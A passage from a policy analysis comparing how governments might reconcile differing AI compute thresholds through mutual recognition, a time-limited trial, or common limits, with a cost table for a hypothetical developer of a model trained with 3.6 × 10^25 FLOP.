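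AI regulators would find it harder to trust each other's test results, because testing methods are less settled. In 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Safety frameworks would be easier to recognize, since they are documents that any regulator can read. Incident reports may be harder to recognize because, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, governments will want to hear directly about serious harm within their borders.

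Recognition can also spread one regulator's mistake. Aviation authorities around the world relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, European regulators insisted on examining the design themselves before letting it fly again. Defenders of divergence fear this kind of shared failure, and it can happen even when every country has a different threshold. Harmonizers worry that developers would file first with the most forgiving regulator and use its approval everywhere else. A government can limit both risks by accepting foreign filings by default while keeping the right to ask questions and run its own tests, though the more it uses that right, the less work recognition saves.

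### A trial period with an agreed end

Governments could also keep their different thresholds for, say, three years and agree now to compare the results. The EU did this with taxes from 2000 to 2002, when it let member countries charge lower value-added tax on labor-intensive services, such as hairdressing and small repairs, to see whether this created jobs. Nine countries took part, and each had to report its results. The European Commission concluded in 2003 that it couldn't identify a clear benefit for employment. Governments extended the experiment several times anyway, and in 2009 they made the lower rates a permanent option.

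A trial of compute thresholds could easily end the same way, because serious incidents are too rare for three years of data to show which threshold is safer. The governments would do better to agree in advance to measure something more common, such as how many models between 10^25 and 10^26 are found to need new safeguards in the evaluations the EU requires. If 10 out of 40 did, California would have strong evidence that its threshold is too high. If none of the 40 did, the true share could still be as high as about 7 percent, so a cautious government might reasonably keep 10^25.

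The thresholds would also become outdated during the trial. If training compute at the frontier grew fourfold a year, it would grow 64-fold in three years, and the governments might be comparing two thresholds that neither still wanted. The agreement would need a default outcome in case the evidence was unclear, because otherwise the governments would probably extend the trial.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June also had a fixed period, but reversed the order. It would have displaced state rules on model development for three years and then let states regulate again. The federal government would have gained experience with a federal rule but would have had no results from stricter states to compare it with.

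Defenders of divergence have reason to oppose any end date, because new training methods will keep creating uncertainty and trying different rules will still be useful after three years. Harmonizers would object to the trial itself, because developers can still choose the jurisdiction with the laxest rule while it runs, and may have to rebuild their compliance work around a new number when it ends.

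### What the developer of a mid-sized model would have to do

The next table applies these arrangements to the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer sells in all five jurisdictions, earns more than $500 million a year and meets South Korea's extra conditions. The costs use the earlier hypothetical figures of $2 million for the first law and $400,000 for each additional one.

| Arrangement | Who covers the model | What the developer does | Cost |
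|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counting method | EU | Calculates one total by the common method and meets the EU's duties | $2 million |
| Common maximum of 10^26 | EU | Meets the EU's duties, as it does now | $2 million |
| Common maximum of 10^25 | All five | Meets the EU's duties and those of the three states and South Korea | $3.6 million |
| Mutual recognition | EU | Meets the EU's duties, with no other required filing for them to replace | $2 million |
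| Three-year trial | EU during the trial | Meets the EU's duties and lets the governments share its results | $2 million, then $0 if they choose 10^26 or $3.6 million if they choose 10^25 |

Most of these arrangements barely affect this developer. A common counting method would have to leave out more than 70 percent of the model's compute to bring it below the EU threshold, which is implausible. Mutual recognition doesn't help, because only one government requires anything of the developer. The developer of a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which all five laws cover, would benefit much more.

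Recognition becomes useful to the smaller developer if governments combine it with a common maximum threshold of 10^25. Suppose recognition raised the share of repeated work that the developer could skip from 80 to 95 percent. Covering the model in all five jurisdictions would then cost $2.4 million, only $400,000 more than the developer pays now, and moving from one of the five to another would no longer free it from these duties. The EU could keep its threshold. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea would each have to lower theirs tenfold, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would prohibit the three states from doing so.
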